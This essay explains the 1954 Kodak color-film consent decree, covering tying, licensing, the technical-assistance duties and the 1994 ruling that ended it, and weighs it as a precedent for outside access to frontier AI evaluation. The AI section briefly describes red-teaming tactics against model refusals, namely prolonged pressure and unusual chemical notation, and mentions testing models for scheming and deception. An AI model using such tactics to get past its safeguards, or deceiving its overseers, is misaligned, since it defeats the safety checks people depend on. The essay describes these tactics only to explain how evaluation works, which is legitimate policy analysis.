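# The 1954 Kodak Consent Decree as a Template for Independent Access to Frontier AI Evaluation

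## How Kodak sold color film, and how frontier AI models are tested

The Eastman Kodak Company dominated amateur photography in the United States for much of the twentieth century. In 1954 it settled a federal antitrust suit over its color film through a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties agree on, often without any finding that someone broke the law. Until then, the price of a roll of Kodak color film had included developing by Kodak. Under the decree, Kodak agreed to sell the film without processing and to help independent laboratories start processing color film.

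The decree might be useful today in regulating artificial intelligence. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, while statutes often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. The companies that train these models and control access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. They run the main safety tests on their own models and largely decide how much of a model an outsider may examine. Some lawmakers and researchers want to require developers to give independent testers access. Kodak's decree looks like a precedent because it made a dominant firm open up a technical service that it had kept to itself, though how good a precedent it is depends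 on the details of both industries.

### Film with the developing already paid for

Kodak sold two color films in 1954. Kodachrome, on sale since 1935, produced slides, and Kodacolor, a negative film, produced paper prints. Much of what is known about the business comes from Judge Telesca, who heard testimony on it forty years later, when Kodak asked his court to lift the decree. A customer bought the roll with processing included, put the exposed film in a mailer, marked any finishing preferences and posted it to a Kodak laboratory (Telesca, 1994, *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co*). The pictures came back in two to three weeks.

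The week after the settlement, Time magazine reported that Kodak had nine processing plants and described a "pay-in-advance system". Photographers complained about the wait, and independent photofinishers, the firms that develop film and make prints or slides from it, complained that Kodak had excluded them.

Prepayment did much to keep independent laboratories out of the market. They had to charge for a service that the customer had already bought from Kodak, and Telesca thought it plain that customers would not pay for processing twice. Even a laboratory that could process film at half of Kodak's cost would hardly have benefited, because customers who had bought Kodak's film had only postage left to pay if they sent it to Kodak.

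Chemistry was also an obstacle, at least for Kodachrome. Color film has separate layers sensitive to red, green and blue light. Development turns the silver compounds in each layer into metallic silver, as in black-and-white film. The color comes from chemicals called dye couplers, which react with the used developer and leave dye where the silver forms. The laboratory then bleaches out the silver, leaving a dye image. In Kodacolor, the couplers were in the film itself, so a single color developer could form all three dyes.

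Kodachrome had no couplers in it. In earlier designs for multilayer color film the couplers had drifted out of their own layers and made dye in the wrong places. Kodachrome's inventors, two professional musicians named Leopold Mannes and Leopold Godowsky Jr., got around this by putting the couplers in the developing solutions. The price of that solution was a laboratory process that had to make the three dyes one at a time. From 1938 it ran roughly like this:

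1. A black-and-white developer used up the silver compounds that the camera had exposed.
2. Red light, shone through the base of the film, exposed what was left in the red-sensitive layer, and a second developer formed cyan dye there.
3. Blue light from the other side did the same for the blue-sensitive layer, and a third developer formed yellow dye.
4. A fourth developer formed magenta dye in the green-sensitive layer.
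5. Bleach and fixer removed the silver, and washing and drying finished the film.

An error in the concentration, temperature or agitation of any bath could distort the colors. Kodak processed the film in large plants where engineers adjusted the process as it ran. These plants had high fixed costs and needed many rolls to cover them. Telesca concluded that a photofinisher without a broad regional base would have found it difficult, if not impossible, to enter the business.

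Kodacolor was simpler and cheaper to copy, but Colby Chandler, who worked on the Kodacolor line as a quality-control engineer and later ran the company, testified that Kodak was adjusting the film almost daily. A laboratory that had mastered the process one month would have needed new technical information from Kodak to keep getting good results the next.

Kodak's laboratories accepted only Kodak film. The company's technicians feared that other makers' film would contaminate the processing chemicals. Bingaman, Wood and colleagues give the same explanation, without disputing it, in *Brief for the United States*, the government's appeal against Telesca's ruling. Whatever the motive, rival film makers could not use Kodak's plants, and rival laboratories could not get Kodak's customers.

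Kodak had over 90 percent of color film sales in 1954 and processed nearly all of its own film. Chandler estimated that color made up about a tenth of all film sales and that Kodachrome outsold Kodacolor ten to one. By those estimates, Kodacolor, the film an independent might realistically have handled, would have been under one percent of the film Americans bought. Kodak had no competitor large enough to measure itself against, so it set its prices by adding a profit to its costs.

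Some of these figures are estimates a retired executive made four decades later. In 1994 Kodak wanted to show how much had changed since 1954, so its witness had little reason to play down the company's old dominance. But the government's lawyers, who wanted to keep the decree, also put Kodak's 1954 share above 90 percent, and nobody in the case seems to have disputed that.

The two sides differ more on why Kodak had the processing business to itself. Telesca attributes this mainly to a complex process that Kodak alone had developed and owned. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge Kodak's control of the technology but give more weight to its practice of selling film only with processing included, which made its share of film its share of processing. The disagreement matters for any attempt to copy the remedy. Banning the sale of film and processing as a package would have been nearly enough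 if the package was the obstacle, but if the obstacle was know-how, customers would still have had film that only Kodak could develop.

### A settlement, and two words for what it stopped

No court ever ruled on whether Kodak's way of selling color film was illegal. The government's complaint charged a violation of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, the parties settled immediately, and Judge John Knight entered the decree "without an adjudication of facts or law", in Telesca's words. An earlier Kodak decree, from 1921, did follow a long trial and a 1915 finding by Judge John Hazel that the company had monopolized amateur photography. The terms of the 1954 decree can therefore be reused, but they have no legal holding behind them.

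Lawyers describe Kodak's practice with two overlapping terms, tying and bundling. Tying means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes a second, as when a café refuses to sell coffee without a pastry. Bundling means offering two products together at one price, whether or not each can also be bought alone. A café that sells coffee and pastries separately but also offers the pair for a dollar less is bundling, and its customers can still buy only the coffee and get a pastry elsewhere.

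Before 1954, Kodak sold color film only with photofinishing included. Sources use different terms for what the 1954 decree banned. The Department of Justice's *Kodak and Section 2 of the Sherman Act Timeline* lists it as a ban on tying, while the appeals court's 1995 opinion in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co* says it stopped Kodak from selling film in a "bundle" with photofinishing. Both descriptions are right. Bingaman and colleagues explain in a footnote that the decree prohibited the package whether or not customers could also buy the film alone, and that it covered even the use of coupons. This is much stricter than a rule that customers must be able to buy film on its own.

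### How a frontier model gets tested

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. In the simplest case, the evaluator sends the model a set of inputs and scores the outputs. To test hacking ability, evaluators may use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system built for the test and retrieve hidden text. To test biological risk, they may ask about the laboratory steps that experts consider the bottleneck in making a weapon. Other evaluations measure tendencies, such as how readily the model deceives. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to get past the model's refusals, for instance by pressing it repeatedly over a long conversation or by writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation.

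A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score, a skilled red-teamer finds problems that a novice misses, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles rather than hacking ability. These weaknesses are one reason to have more than one party test a model.

At present, the developer's own staff do the core testing of frontier AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. An internal team first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may support either stage, and the developer chooses when and in how much depth.

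Several kinds of outsiders test frontier models. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in this testing. METR, a nonprofit, builds tasks that measure how well a model can do AI research on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Academic researchers write many of the standard tests and run them on public products. Developers also pay specialists in fields such as cybersecurity to test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems.

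These people have different relationships with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum sorts their work by purpose. Some assessors confirm the developer's results by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Some apply their own methods. Others supply expertise the company lacks, and the Forum notes that their work is less about checking safety claims than about designing tests for the company. A biosecurity expert on such a contract is useful, but is more like a technician in a Kodak plant than an independent photofinisher. Only the first two groups do what advocates of outside testing have in mind.

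What an outside evaluator can learn depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Most outside evaluators had only this at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Deeper access is anything beyond that, such as a version of the model without its safeguards or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It can also mean access to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Internal documents count too, since they can show how the company ran its own tests.

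The difference matters when a model refuses a request. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A version with limited safety training would help settle the question, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors may sometimes need one. It also says that developers should share only the minimum information necessary and should protect their training data and weights. Kodak likewise gave a technical reason, the risk of contamination, for keeping outsiders' material away from its process, and it benefited from keeping that material away. AI developers have a stronger case, because stolen weights cannot be recalled, but in both cases outsiders have trouble judging how much of the caution is necessary.

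An audit differs from an evaluation, although the two overlap. An auditor checks a developer's practices and claims against a standard, with or without testing the model. If a company states that it used a certain amount of computing power in training, or that only a few employees can copy the weights, the auditor cannot verify either claim by questioning the model. The auditor has to see records, inspect systems and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing therefore requires "deep, secure access to non-public information" and covers the whole company. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

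Evaluations and audits also go out of date. Developers often change their models and the software around them, much as Kodak kept changing Kodacolor for a time. They frequently do so without giving outside assessors the access needed to test again. Assessors with a right to test a model only once, before release, would learn little about the product as it was six months later.

### The question in two parts

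Brundage and colleagues draw guidance from food and product safety, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (hiring people to attack one's own computer systems) and financial auditing. They do not include antitrust settlements, but the Kodak decree deals with a problem familiar to outside evaluators, which is that nobody else can work on a company's product without its cooperation.

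It is unclear whether the decree's remedies would suit AI evaluation. Kodak could separate film from processing simply by quoting a price for each. It is less obvious what an AI developer would have to separate, or whether evaluators lack the kind of instructions and technical help that Kodak gave to laboratories.

The other part is whether the conditions that justified those remedies exist in AI. Kodak had nine-tenths of its market, and its customers had already paid it for processing that other firms were eager to sell them. A photofinisher gave customers their pictures, whereas an evaluator judges another company's product. The buyer of an AI service may never have asked for that judgment, and the developer may not want to hear it.

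## What the 1954 decree required of Kodak

Kodak and the Justice Department finished writing the decree before the department sued. *Antitrust in 1954*, a speech Barnes (1955) gave to New York lawyers as head of the department's antitrust division, describes the negotiations. In July 1954 the department gave Kodak a copy of the complaint it intended to file, and Kodak asked to negotiate first. The two sides agreed on the outline by August and worked on the details until early December, with 114 hours of meetings in Washington. The federal court in Buffalo received the complaint and the decree together on December 21.

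Of the 23 civil cases Barnes's division filed that year, it settled seven in this way. He thought the Kodak decree was as effective as anything he could think of for restoring competition, though he was praising his own settlement five weeks after the court entered it. According to *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002), the government had originally wanted more than the decree required and had sought the divestiture (forced sale) of Kodak's nine processing plants.

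Kodak agreed to the decree without a trial, so no judge had to fit the terms to proven violations. The terms show what Kodak was willing to sign rather than fight a Sherman Act case, but they are much weaker evidence of what a court could have forced on an unwilling company.

Neither side treated the terms as final. Kodak's lawyer told the court that the decree was the best the two sides could devise, but that "we cannot foresee how the business of processing colored film will develop". The company might therefore ask for changes later, either under the decree's own provisions or under the court's general power to revise a judgment that was no longer fair. The government did not object, as Telesca noted when Kodak did so four decades later.

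The decree had seventeen sections. Telesca summarized the important ones by number in his 1994 opinion, and Crandall and Elzinga, who worked from the published decree, added several details he left out.

### Separate prices for film and processing

Section V, as quoted by Bingaman and colleagues, permanently barred Kodak from tying "or otherwise connecting in any manner" the sale of its color film and the processing of that film. Kodak could not make customers buy processing with their film or buy film in order to get processing, and it had to charge separately for each. It could stay in the processing business, and customers could keep using its laboratories if they chose to pay for the service.

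An example with invented prices shows why this was necessary. Suppose Kodak sells a roll for $5, of which $2 is for the film and $3 for processing. An independent laboratory can process the roll for $1.50 and offers to do it for $2, a third less than Kodak's implicit price. The customer has already paid Kodak the full $5, so sending the roll to Kodak costs perhaps ten cents in postage, while using the independent costs another $2. A customer who would pay 50 cents extra to have the pictures this week would pay the independent at most 60 cents. The independent loses the sale, despite being faster and charging less for processing, because it cannot cover its $1.50 cost at that price.

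The table compares three ways of pricing the same roll, leaving out postage. All the prices are invented.

| Kodak's pricing | Total cost with Kodak processing | Total cost with independent processing |
|---|---|---|
| $5 with processing included, film not sold alone | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| $5 with processing, or $4.50 for film alone | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| $2 for film and $3 for processing, no package | $5.00 | $4.00 |

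If the decree had only required Kodak to also sell film on its own, Kodak could still have used the second kind of pricing. Customers who bought only the film would have saved just 50 cents, and no independent could have processed a roll for that amount. This is a good reason to ban optional packages and coupons as well as compulsory ones, as Section V did.

Separate prices alone would not have protected independent processors. Kodak could have charged $4.50 for film and 50 cents for processing, which would have left the independent where it was in the second row. Kodak would have lost money on processing and made it back on film, where it had little competition. A ban on packages would not have prevented this tactic. General antitrust law might have, and so might the decree's divestiture clause, which gave Kodak a reason to want independents to survive.

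Kodak also had to stop controlling retail prices. Until 1954 it used "fair trade" contracts to fix the price at which dealers sold its film. Federal law allowed such contracts for some goods, but Barnes argued that the exemption did not cover Kodak's color film. The exemption applied only to products in free and open competition, and Kodak had a monopoly. It also covered only goods, not services, and the fixed price of a roll included an "unsegregated charge" for processing. Kodak also owned retail stores that competed with the dealers whose prices it was fixing.

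The decree canceled these contracts and banned new ones. This helped separate the price of film from the price of processing in practice, since a dealer bound to a single price that included processing could not sell a cheaper roll to a customer who wanted it developed elsewhere. Crandall and Elzinga report that the decree also stopped Kodak from using similar contracts to control the resale price of its print materials.

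### Teaching competitors the process

Separate prices gave customers a reason to try an independent laboratory, but few laboratories processed color film. Barnes cited a photofinishers' trade association in which only about 150 of the 1,400 members processed any, and those on a limited scale. Many of the others presumably had plants and customers from black-and-white work. To process Kodak's color film, they needed permission to use its patents, instructions, machines and materials, and the decree had a section on each.

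Section VI required Kodak to license its color processing methods and machinery to anyone who asked, at reasonable royalties and without discriminating among applicants. This is called a compulsory license, meaning that the patent owner must let others use the invention, free or for a reasonable fee. A license protected a laboratory from being sued for infringement, but the laboratory still had to learn how to keep four chemical baths at the right strength.

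Section VII required Kodak to write detailed manuals and supply them for $100 to anyone with a genuine desire to enter the business. Colby Chandler, the former Kodak engineer, remembered that the three manuals for Kodacolor made a stack about a foot high. The low fee let a firm study the process before deciding whether to convert its existing plant, build a new one or stay out. Kodak also had to issue annual supplements for seven years, according to Crandall and Elzinga.

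A yearly supplement could not keep up with a film that Kodak was adjusting almost daily. Section VIII probably filled some of that gap. A laboratory that had a manual could ask Kodak to send a technical adviser to help apply the methods at the laboratory's plant. It could also send people to Kodak's plants up to four times a year to watch the work and ask for advice. This is the most striking duty in the decree because Kodak had to do more than hand over documents: its own experts had to help other firms get good enough to take its customers.

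Section IX required Kodak to provide the plans and specifications of its processing machines so that competitors could build similar ones. Section XI required it to supply the necessary chemicals and other materials. Crandall and Elzinga write that Kodak had previously refused to sell independents the paper and chemicals needed to finish its film. Without Section XI, a laboratory could have paid for a license, read the manuals and built the machines but still lacked the materials to run them.

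Section X seems out of place beside the rest because it concerned which film Kodak sold. It required Kodak to offer Ektachrome, another slide film, in every size in which it offered Kodachrome. This was probably because Ektachrome, like Kodacolor, had its dye couplers in the film, which made it much easier to process than Kodachrome. Photographers could then get a slide film that a smaller laboratory could realistically process, in whatever size their cameras took.

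Finally, Section XIII required Kodak to announce all these changes publicly. This small duty was useful because most of the others applied only on request, and photofinishers could not request manuals they had never heard of.

### Seven years to show results

Seven years after the decree took effect, Section XII would require Kodak to sell enough of its plants to reduce its share of the country's capacity for processing its still color film to 50 percent or less. Kodak could avoid this by showing the court that buyers of the film could use an independent processor and that independents were handling a substantial volume.

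Crandall and Elzinga describe this clause once as a limit on Kodak's share of the photofinishing market and once, in more detail, as a limit on its share of processing capacity. The difference matters because a company can own most of an industry's capacity and still lose much of the work if its plants are half empty. The test for whether Kodak could keep its plants set no fixed percentage, only the word "substantial", which the court had to define. The clause covered only still film, although Kodak also sold Kodachrome for movie cameras.

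Section XII strengthened the decree's earlier sections. A company can obey an order to help its rivals but do it badly, by offering an adviser who is never available or writing a manual that is accurate but useless. Officials would have a hard time proving bad faith. Section XII made that unnecessary by requiring Kodak to prove that competition existed. Kodak could have delivered every manual on time and still lost plants if nobody had managed to compete with it. It satisfied the court in 1961 and kept the plants.

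The threat of divestiture also gave Kodak a reason not to underprice processing. If Kodak had charged 50 cents to deprive the independents of business, as in the invented example, it would have reached the deadline without the competitors it needed. This is an inference from how the clause worked. Barnes did not mention divestiture when he described the relief to the New York lawyers, so his speech does not show how important the department considered it.

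### Was it mainly a rule about prices?

Short accounts of the decree usually describe only its rule on how Kodak could price film, leaving out most of what Kodak agreed to do in 1954. In November 1995, when the government gave up its fight to keep the decree, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Longstanding Restraints Against Kodak* described it as a bar on including photofinishing costs in the price of film. The Department of Justice timeline is just as narrow. That description was fair by the 1990s, because the duties to license and assist had expired and Section V was the only provision still affecting how Kodak did business.

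Telesca thought the decree's main purpose was to end Kodak's technological advantage in processing and "create a market where there had been none before", and that Sections VI through XIII were the means of doing so. He considered Section V secondary but necessary, because the new industry would have been "stillborn" if Kodak had gone on including processing in the price of film. The appeals court likewise wrote in 1995 that the decree "principally" required Kodak to make its technology available to competitors.

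This reading suited the result Telesca reached. If the decree was mainly about spreading technology, and Kodak had finished that decades earlier, there was less reason to keep the ban on packages. Barnes, who had no such dispute to address in 1955, called the combined charge "one of the keys" to Kodak's monopoly of processing. He expected independents to be able to compete once they had Kodak's patents, technology and materials. Bingaman and colleagues, who wanted to keep Section V, also credit both parts of the decree with bringing competition into photofinishing.

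The common account wrongly omits the transfer of technology, but Telesca may have ranked the two parts of the settlement more confidently than the evidence allows. Independents needed both the know-how and customers who had not already paid Kodak for processing. A law modeled only on Section V would copy the simplest part of the settlement and omit most of what independents got from Kodak.

The decree did much less about film itself. It required no sale of Kodak's film factories, and the licenses covered processing. Crandall and Elzinga criticize the government for this, arguing that Kodak's power came from its supremacy in making and selling color film, while the government challenged the tying of photofinishing instead. They also note that Kodak never licensed its film technology. The government in effect accepted Kodak's dominance in film and tried to open photofinishing to competition.

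### An earlier settlement over movie film

Kodak had agreed to some of these ideas before. In 1947 the government sued Kodak and two Technicolor companies, alleging that they had conspired to restrain trade in professional color cinematography, meaning the sale, processing and printing of color film for motion pictures. Kodak denied the allegations but consented to a judgment in November 1948. Again there was no trial and no finding of fact or law, and the judgment, *United States v. Technicolor Inc., et al* (U.S. District Court, S.D. California, 1948), states that Kodak admitted nothing.

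The best-known term of that judgment required Kodak to license thirteen listed patents for free. For another fourteen, Kodak could charge only what it already owed to somebody else for granting the license. For patents it applied for or acquired over the next five years, it could charge a reasonable royalty. *United States' Motion to Terminate Legacy Antitrust Judgments* (Rouse and Sambat, 2019) simplifies these terms to a duty to license Kodak's patents to any applicant without royalties.

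The two settlements differed in other ways too:

| | 1948 judgment | 1954 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Professional color movie film | Amateur color film |
| Existing patents | Free, or at the royalty Kodak itself owed | Reasonable royalty |
| Manuals | Free to patent licensees | $100 |
| Updates | Free in 1950 and 1951, then at cost for five years | Annual for seven years |
| Advisers and plant visits | No duty | On request, with up to four visits a year |
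| Supplies | Film, without discrimination among users | Processing chemicals and materials |
| Sale of plants | No duty | After seven years, unless independents were competing |

Licensees got cheaper patents in 1948 and much more practical help in 1954, when the department accepted royalties in a decree that added advisers, plant visits and the threat of divestiture. The likely licensees may explain some of the difference. A laboratory that printed films for Hollywood would have needed less teaching than a firm that developed snapshots for drugstores, and a good adviser was probably worth more to a small photofinisher than a free patent. The government may also have learned from the first settlement, although Barnes did not say so.

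The 1948 judgment also spells out what happens when the parties disagree about a "reasonable" royalty. An applicant asked for a license and Kodak named its price. If they could not agree within 60 days, the applicant could go to court, where Kodak had to prove that the price was reasonable. In the meantime the applicant could use the patent without paying, unless the court set a temporary rate, and any final rate applied back to the date of the court application. Kodak therefore could not delay a competitor by haggling. It also could not avoid these terms by selling the patents, because a buyer had to promise the court to honor them.

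Other clauses addressed less obvious ways Kodak could frustrate the judgment. If film ran short for four weeks in a row during the first five years, Kodak had to ration it by customers' current needs, not their past purchases. Rationing by past purchases would have left new customers with little or nothing. Kodak could have a licensee's books checked to determine the royalties due, but only by an independent auditor or someone else acceptable to both sides, who could tell Kodak only the amount. A small laboratory could therefore use Kodak's patents without showing its accounts to its largest competitor.

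The government got broader rights of inspection. To check compliance, Justice Department officials could read Kodak's relevant records, interview its staff and require written reports. They had to keep what they learned within the department, except in court proceedings to enforce the judgment or where the law required disclosure. Neither these powers nor the judgment had an end date. Rouse and Sambat explain that perpetual judgments were normal until 1979, when the antitrust division began limiting nearly all of them to ten years. The 1948 judgment was still in force when they asked the court to terminate it in 2019, by which time all the patents had expired and Hollywood was increasingly using digital cameras.

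## What happened to color film processing, and why the decree ended

The 1954 decree did not last as long as the judgment on movie film. Telesca ended it in May 1994, along with the 1921 decree, because he thought it had achieved its purpose. Independent laboratories had taken over most color processing, and he found that Kodak could no longer dominate either processing or film. The Justice Department agreed with him about the laboratories but lost its argument that Kodak could still dominate film.

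### Independents take over the work

Donald Becker, who ran the photofinishing business Stanley Photo Service in 1954, testified forty years later that competitors were starting to catch up with Kodak within two to three years of the decree. Telesca reports that as more laboratories opened, customers got their pictures back much sooner and prices fell steadily, but gives no price figures.

Gawain Weaver's *Kodachrome Dating Working Copy 2024* (2024), a guide to dating old slides, reports that a roll of Kodachrome became about 43 percent cheaper once Kodak stopped including processing. Customers did not save that much, since they now had to pay separately for processing. But the figure suggests that roughly two-fifths of what customers had been paying Kodak was now open to competition from independent processors.

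In 1961 the court found that Kodak had satisfied several of the decree's provisions. Bingaman and colleagues write that by about 1968 the company was processing less than 5 percent of its own film. Meanwhile, color had grown from about a tenth of the film market to half.

The independents took longer to match Kodak's quality. Colby Chandler, the former Kodak engineer, testified that some only began to equal Kodak's laboratories in the late 1960s or early 1970s. By then Kodak had already lost nearly all the work, presumably because customers cared more about price and speed. The same tradeoff would be more worrying in AI evaluation, because the reader of a bad safety test, unlike someone looking at a bad print, may have no way to tell that it is bad.

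### Who processed Kodachrome

The 5 percent figure combines films that were easy to process with films that were hard to process, so it doesn't rule out that independents took over Kodacolor and Ektachrome while Kodak kept Kodachrome to itself.

Kodak did not keep color film processing to itself. By 1961, about twenty companies held licenses to process Kodachrome, according to Bauer's *Organization and Operation of a Chain of Color Film Processing Laboratories* (1961). That was a small number for an industry whose trade association had 1,400 members in the mid-1950s, and Weaver also says the technical demands limited how many independents took on the work.

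Bauer worked for one of the licensees, Dynacolor, which had started in 1949 in Rochester, Kodak's home city. Within a few years it had developed its own Kodachrome-type slide film and was learning to process it. After the decree, Dynacolor put all its available capital into processing, moved to a larger plant and built five machines to Kodak's exact specifications, so it was ready when Kodachrome without prepaid processing became available in quantity in 1956. By 1961 it had laboratories in or near Rochester, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles and Washington, and it returned film to local photofinishers within 8 to 24 hours, whereas Kodak had taken weeks.

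In 1960 Dynacolor processed more than 10 million rolls of color film, though Bauer does not say how many were Kodachrome. Each plant ran test strips every hour and sent a sample to Rochester every day, where staff checked for drift in color, speed and contrast. The company made its own dye couplers for Kodachrome. It had trouble finding experienced supervisors, so it trained its own and hired plant managers from other industries.

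Dynacolor temporarily stopped making film to pay for its processing plants, so a decree meant to weaken Kodak's hold on processing also took a small competitor out of film manufacturing. Dynacolor expected to be processing its own film again within a year of Bauer's paper.

Kodak closed its last American laboratory for processing Kodachrome in 2004 and its last one worldwide, in Switzerland, in 2006. After that, Dwayne's, an independent laboratory in Kansas, was the only one still processing the film, until it finished the final roll in December 2010.

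### Minilabs, and Kodak's return

Until the late 1970s, most photofinishing took place in macrolabs, large plants that collected film by mail or from shops. The minilab, a machine small enough for a shop floor, could return prints in an hour. Bingaman and colleagues date the first American minilab to 1977, while Telesca says they arrived in the early 1980s. Both could be right if there were few at first.

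A new minilab cost as little as $40,000, while a macrolab cost $2 million or more. A camera shop could now process film without a regional network of customers. The need for such a network had been one of the main obstacles in 1954. By 1992, nearly 22,000 minilabs were operating in the United States, with at least 30 in every state. Their share of photofinishing rose from 25 percent in 1986 to 36 percent in 1992, while the share held by wholesale macrolabs, which process film for retailers under contract, fell from 45 percent to 36. Mail-order laboratories fell from 21 percent to 7, and laboratories owned by retail chains rose from 17 to 21. The 1986 figures in Telesca's opinion add up to 108 percent, so at least one of them is wrong, but the direction of the changes is plausible.

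Kodak also began buying its way back into photofinishing in 1986, mainly through Qualex, a joint venture that grew by acquisition to 65 laboratories. By 1994 Qualex had about 70 percent of wholesale photofinishing and was the second-largest operator of minilabs. Together, Qualex, Fuji and Konica had 95 percent of the wholesale business. Wholesale work was only about a third of all photofinishing, however, and Qualex's share of the whole market was about 30 percent.

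Telesca called Qualex an independent corporation in which Kodak held 49 percent. The government argued that Kodak already dominated Qualex and could take full control at any time. Three months after the ruling, Kodak bought out its partner for $150 million.

None of this violated the decree. The clause that could have forced Kodak to sell plants provided for only one test of competition, after seven years. Once that test had taken place in 1961, the clause could not protect competition in the decree's thirty-second year, and none of the remaining provisions stopped Kodak from buying laboratories.

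### The test for ending a decree

Kodak asked the court in May 1993 to modify or end both decrees. The only part of the 1954 decree still in dispute was its ban on selling film and processing as a package. Kodak said it wanted to offer optional packages, such as single-use cameras with processing included or coupons for photofinishing, without forcing film buyers to pay for processing. Independent photofinishers wrote to the court that such offers would drive them out of business. Most of the government's witnesses were Kodak's competitors, and Judge Telesca remarked that no Kodak customer had testified to complain.

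The parties first had to argue about how much Kodak needed to prove. The Supreme Court had provided three tests:

- *Swift* (1932), a case about meatpackers, required "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions".
- *United Shoe* (1968) explained that *Swift* should not be read so literally. A court could not relax an antitrust decree for the defendant's benefit until the decree had fully achieved its purposes.
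- *Rufo* (1992), a case about conditions in a county jail, required a significant change in circumstances and a modification suited to that change.

Telesca applied *Rufo*. The government had argued for *Swift*, but on appeal it relied on *United Shoe* instead and said that *Rufo* was too lenient for antitrust. In August 1995 the appeals court drew on both *United Shoe* and *Rufo*. The judges wrote that a company should ordinarily show that a decree has substantially achieved its basic purposes, but that a court may sometimes end one for other reasons, such as a change in the facts or the law. They upheld the ruling because Telesca had in effect made Kodak prove that it no longer had market power (the ability to profitably raise prices or exclude competitors) and that consumers would benefit.

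The strictness of *United Shoe* depends on the purpose that a court reads into the decree. Telesca thought that the purpose was to create a competitive photofinishing industry, which plainly existed by 1994. Bingaman, Wood and colleagues' *Reply Brief for the United States* described the purpose as protecting consumers from Kodak's market power, including its power in film. That reading is generous, since the decree had left Kodak's film business almost untouched, but it explains why the government cared about the ban. As long as Kodak dominated film, it could use film to recapture processing. An access law for AI developers would raise the same question. Its duties could end once outside evaluators are established, or last as long as a developer can shut them out again.

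The government also argued that if companies could easily escape their promises, officials would have more reason to demand breakups at the start of other cases. Nearly 1,200 federal antitrust decrees were in force, and the government could not recall a court ever ending one over its objection. Even so, the department did not take the case to the Supreme Court and, the Los Angeles Times reported, gave no reason.

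### A third of the world or two-thirds of America

The government had never argued that the decrees should remain if Kodak lacked market power, and on appeal it did not claim that Kodak had such power in photofinishing. The case therefore depended on whether Kodak had market power in film. Kodak sold 67 percent of the film rolls in the United States and received 75 percent of the revenue. It had 36 percent of what Telesca called the world market (the United States, Western Europe and Japan), and Fuji had 34 percent.

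Kodak's economist, Jerry Hausman of MIT, argued that the relevant market for film was worldwide. Five companies made all the film, using much the same emulsions everywhere, and about a third of the film sold in America already came from abroad. He believed the foreign manufacturers had spare capacity and could send more film if Kodak raised its American prices. He relied partly on a rule proposed by the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner, which counts all of a distant seller's output as part of a local market once the seller has shown that it can sell there.

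The government answered that spare film in Japan was no threat to Kodak if Americans did not want it. Kodak's own surveys found that half of American consumers would buy only Kodak and another 40 percent preferred it. Fuji charged dealers about 10 percent less for film of equal quality, yet had only 10 to 12 percent of American sales. Kodak also charged its highest wholesale prices in the United States, where it was strongest. It charged less in Europe, where it had 43 percent of sales, and still less in Japan, where it had 6 percent. The government reasoned that if Kodak could charge Americans more than other people for the same film, the United States was a separate market.

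Telesca gave the price comparison no weight because it covered a single point in time, and exchange rates and distribution costs differed between countries. He also found that American shoppers paid only a small premium for Kodak over Fuji, about 1 percent at mass merchandisers and 4.5 percent in food and drug stores.

Kodak's shares of rolls and revenue give another rough measure of its price premium. If 67 percent of the rolls brought in 75 percent of the money, the average Kodak roll sold for nearly 50 percent more than the average competing roll. This exaggerates the premium on comparable film, because competitors also made cheap store-brand film, which the 1921 decree barred Kodak from doing. Kodak gave that explanation for the gap. Still, comparing Kodak with Fuji alone probably understates Kodak's position, since Fuji was its closest competitor and the other brands were cheaper.

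The appeals court accepted that the relevant market was worldwide, while acknowledging that Kodak's dominance in the United States "cannot seriously be disputed". It added that another judge might have weighed the evidence differently. But it had to decide only whether Telesca had abused his discretion, a test that is much easier for a ruling to pass than a fresh review of the evidence.

### What an elasticity of 2 means

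Telesca also held that Kodak lacked market power even if one looked only at the United States. He reasoned that customers would leave if Kodak charged more, relying on Hausman's estimate from supermarket checkout data that a 5 percent price increase would cut Kodak's sales by 10 percent. Economists call the ratio of the sales loss to the price increase, here 2, the own elasticity of demand.

The government accepted the number but drew the opposite conclusion. It assumed that Kodak was already charging the most profitable price, which depends partly on marginal cost, the cost of making one more roll. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kodak charges $4 a roll and sells 100 rolls, and that a 5 percent change in price moves sales 10 percent in the opposite direction. The table shows revenue minus the marginal cost of every roll.

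| Marginal cost per roll | Price $3.80, 110 rolls | Price $4.00, 100 rolls | Price $4.20, 90 rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $308 | $300 | $288 |
| $2 | $198 | $200 | $198 |
| $3 | $88 | $100 | $108 |

If a roll cost $3 to make, Kodak would do better by raising its price, and if it cost $1, by cutting it. Of these three costs, only $2 makes $4 the best price. The general formula, known as the Lerner index, is:

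(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

With an elasticity of 2, half the price is margin over marginal cost. On this reading, customers were ready to leave because Kodak had already raised its price as far as was profitable. A pure monopolist would face the same reaction, since it raises its price until a further increase would reduce its profit.

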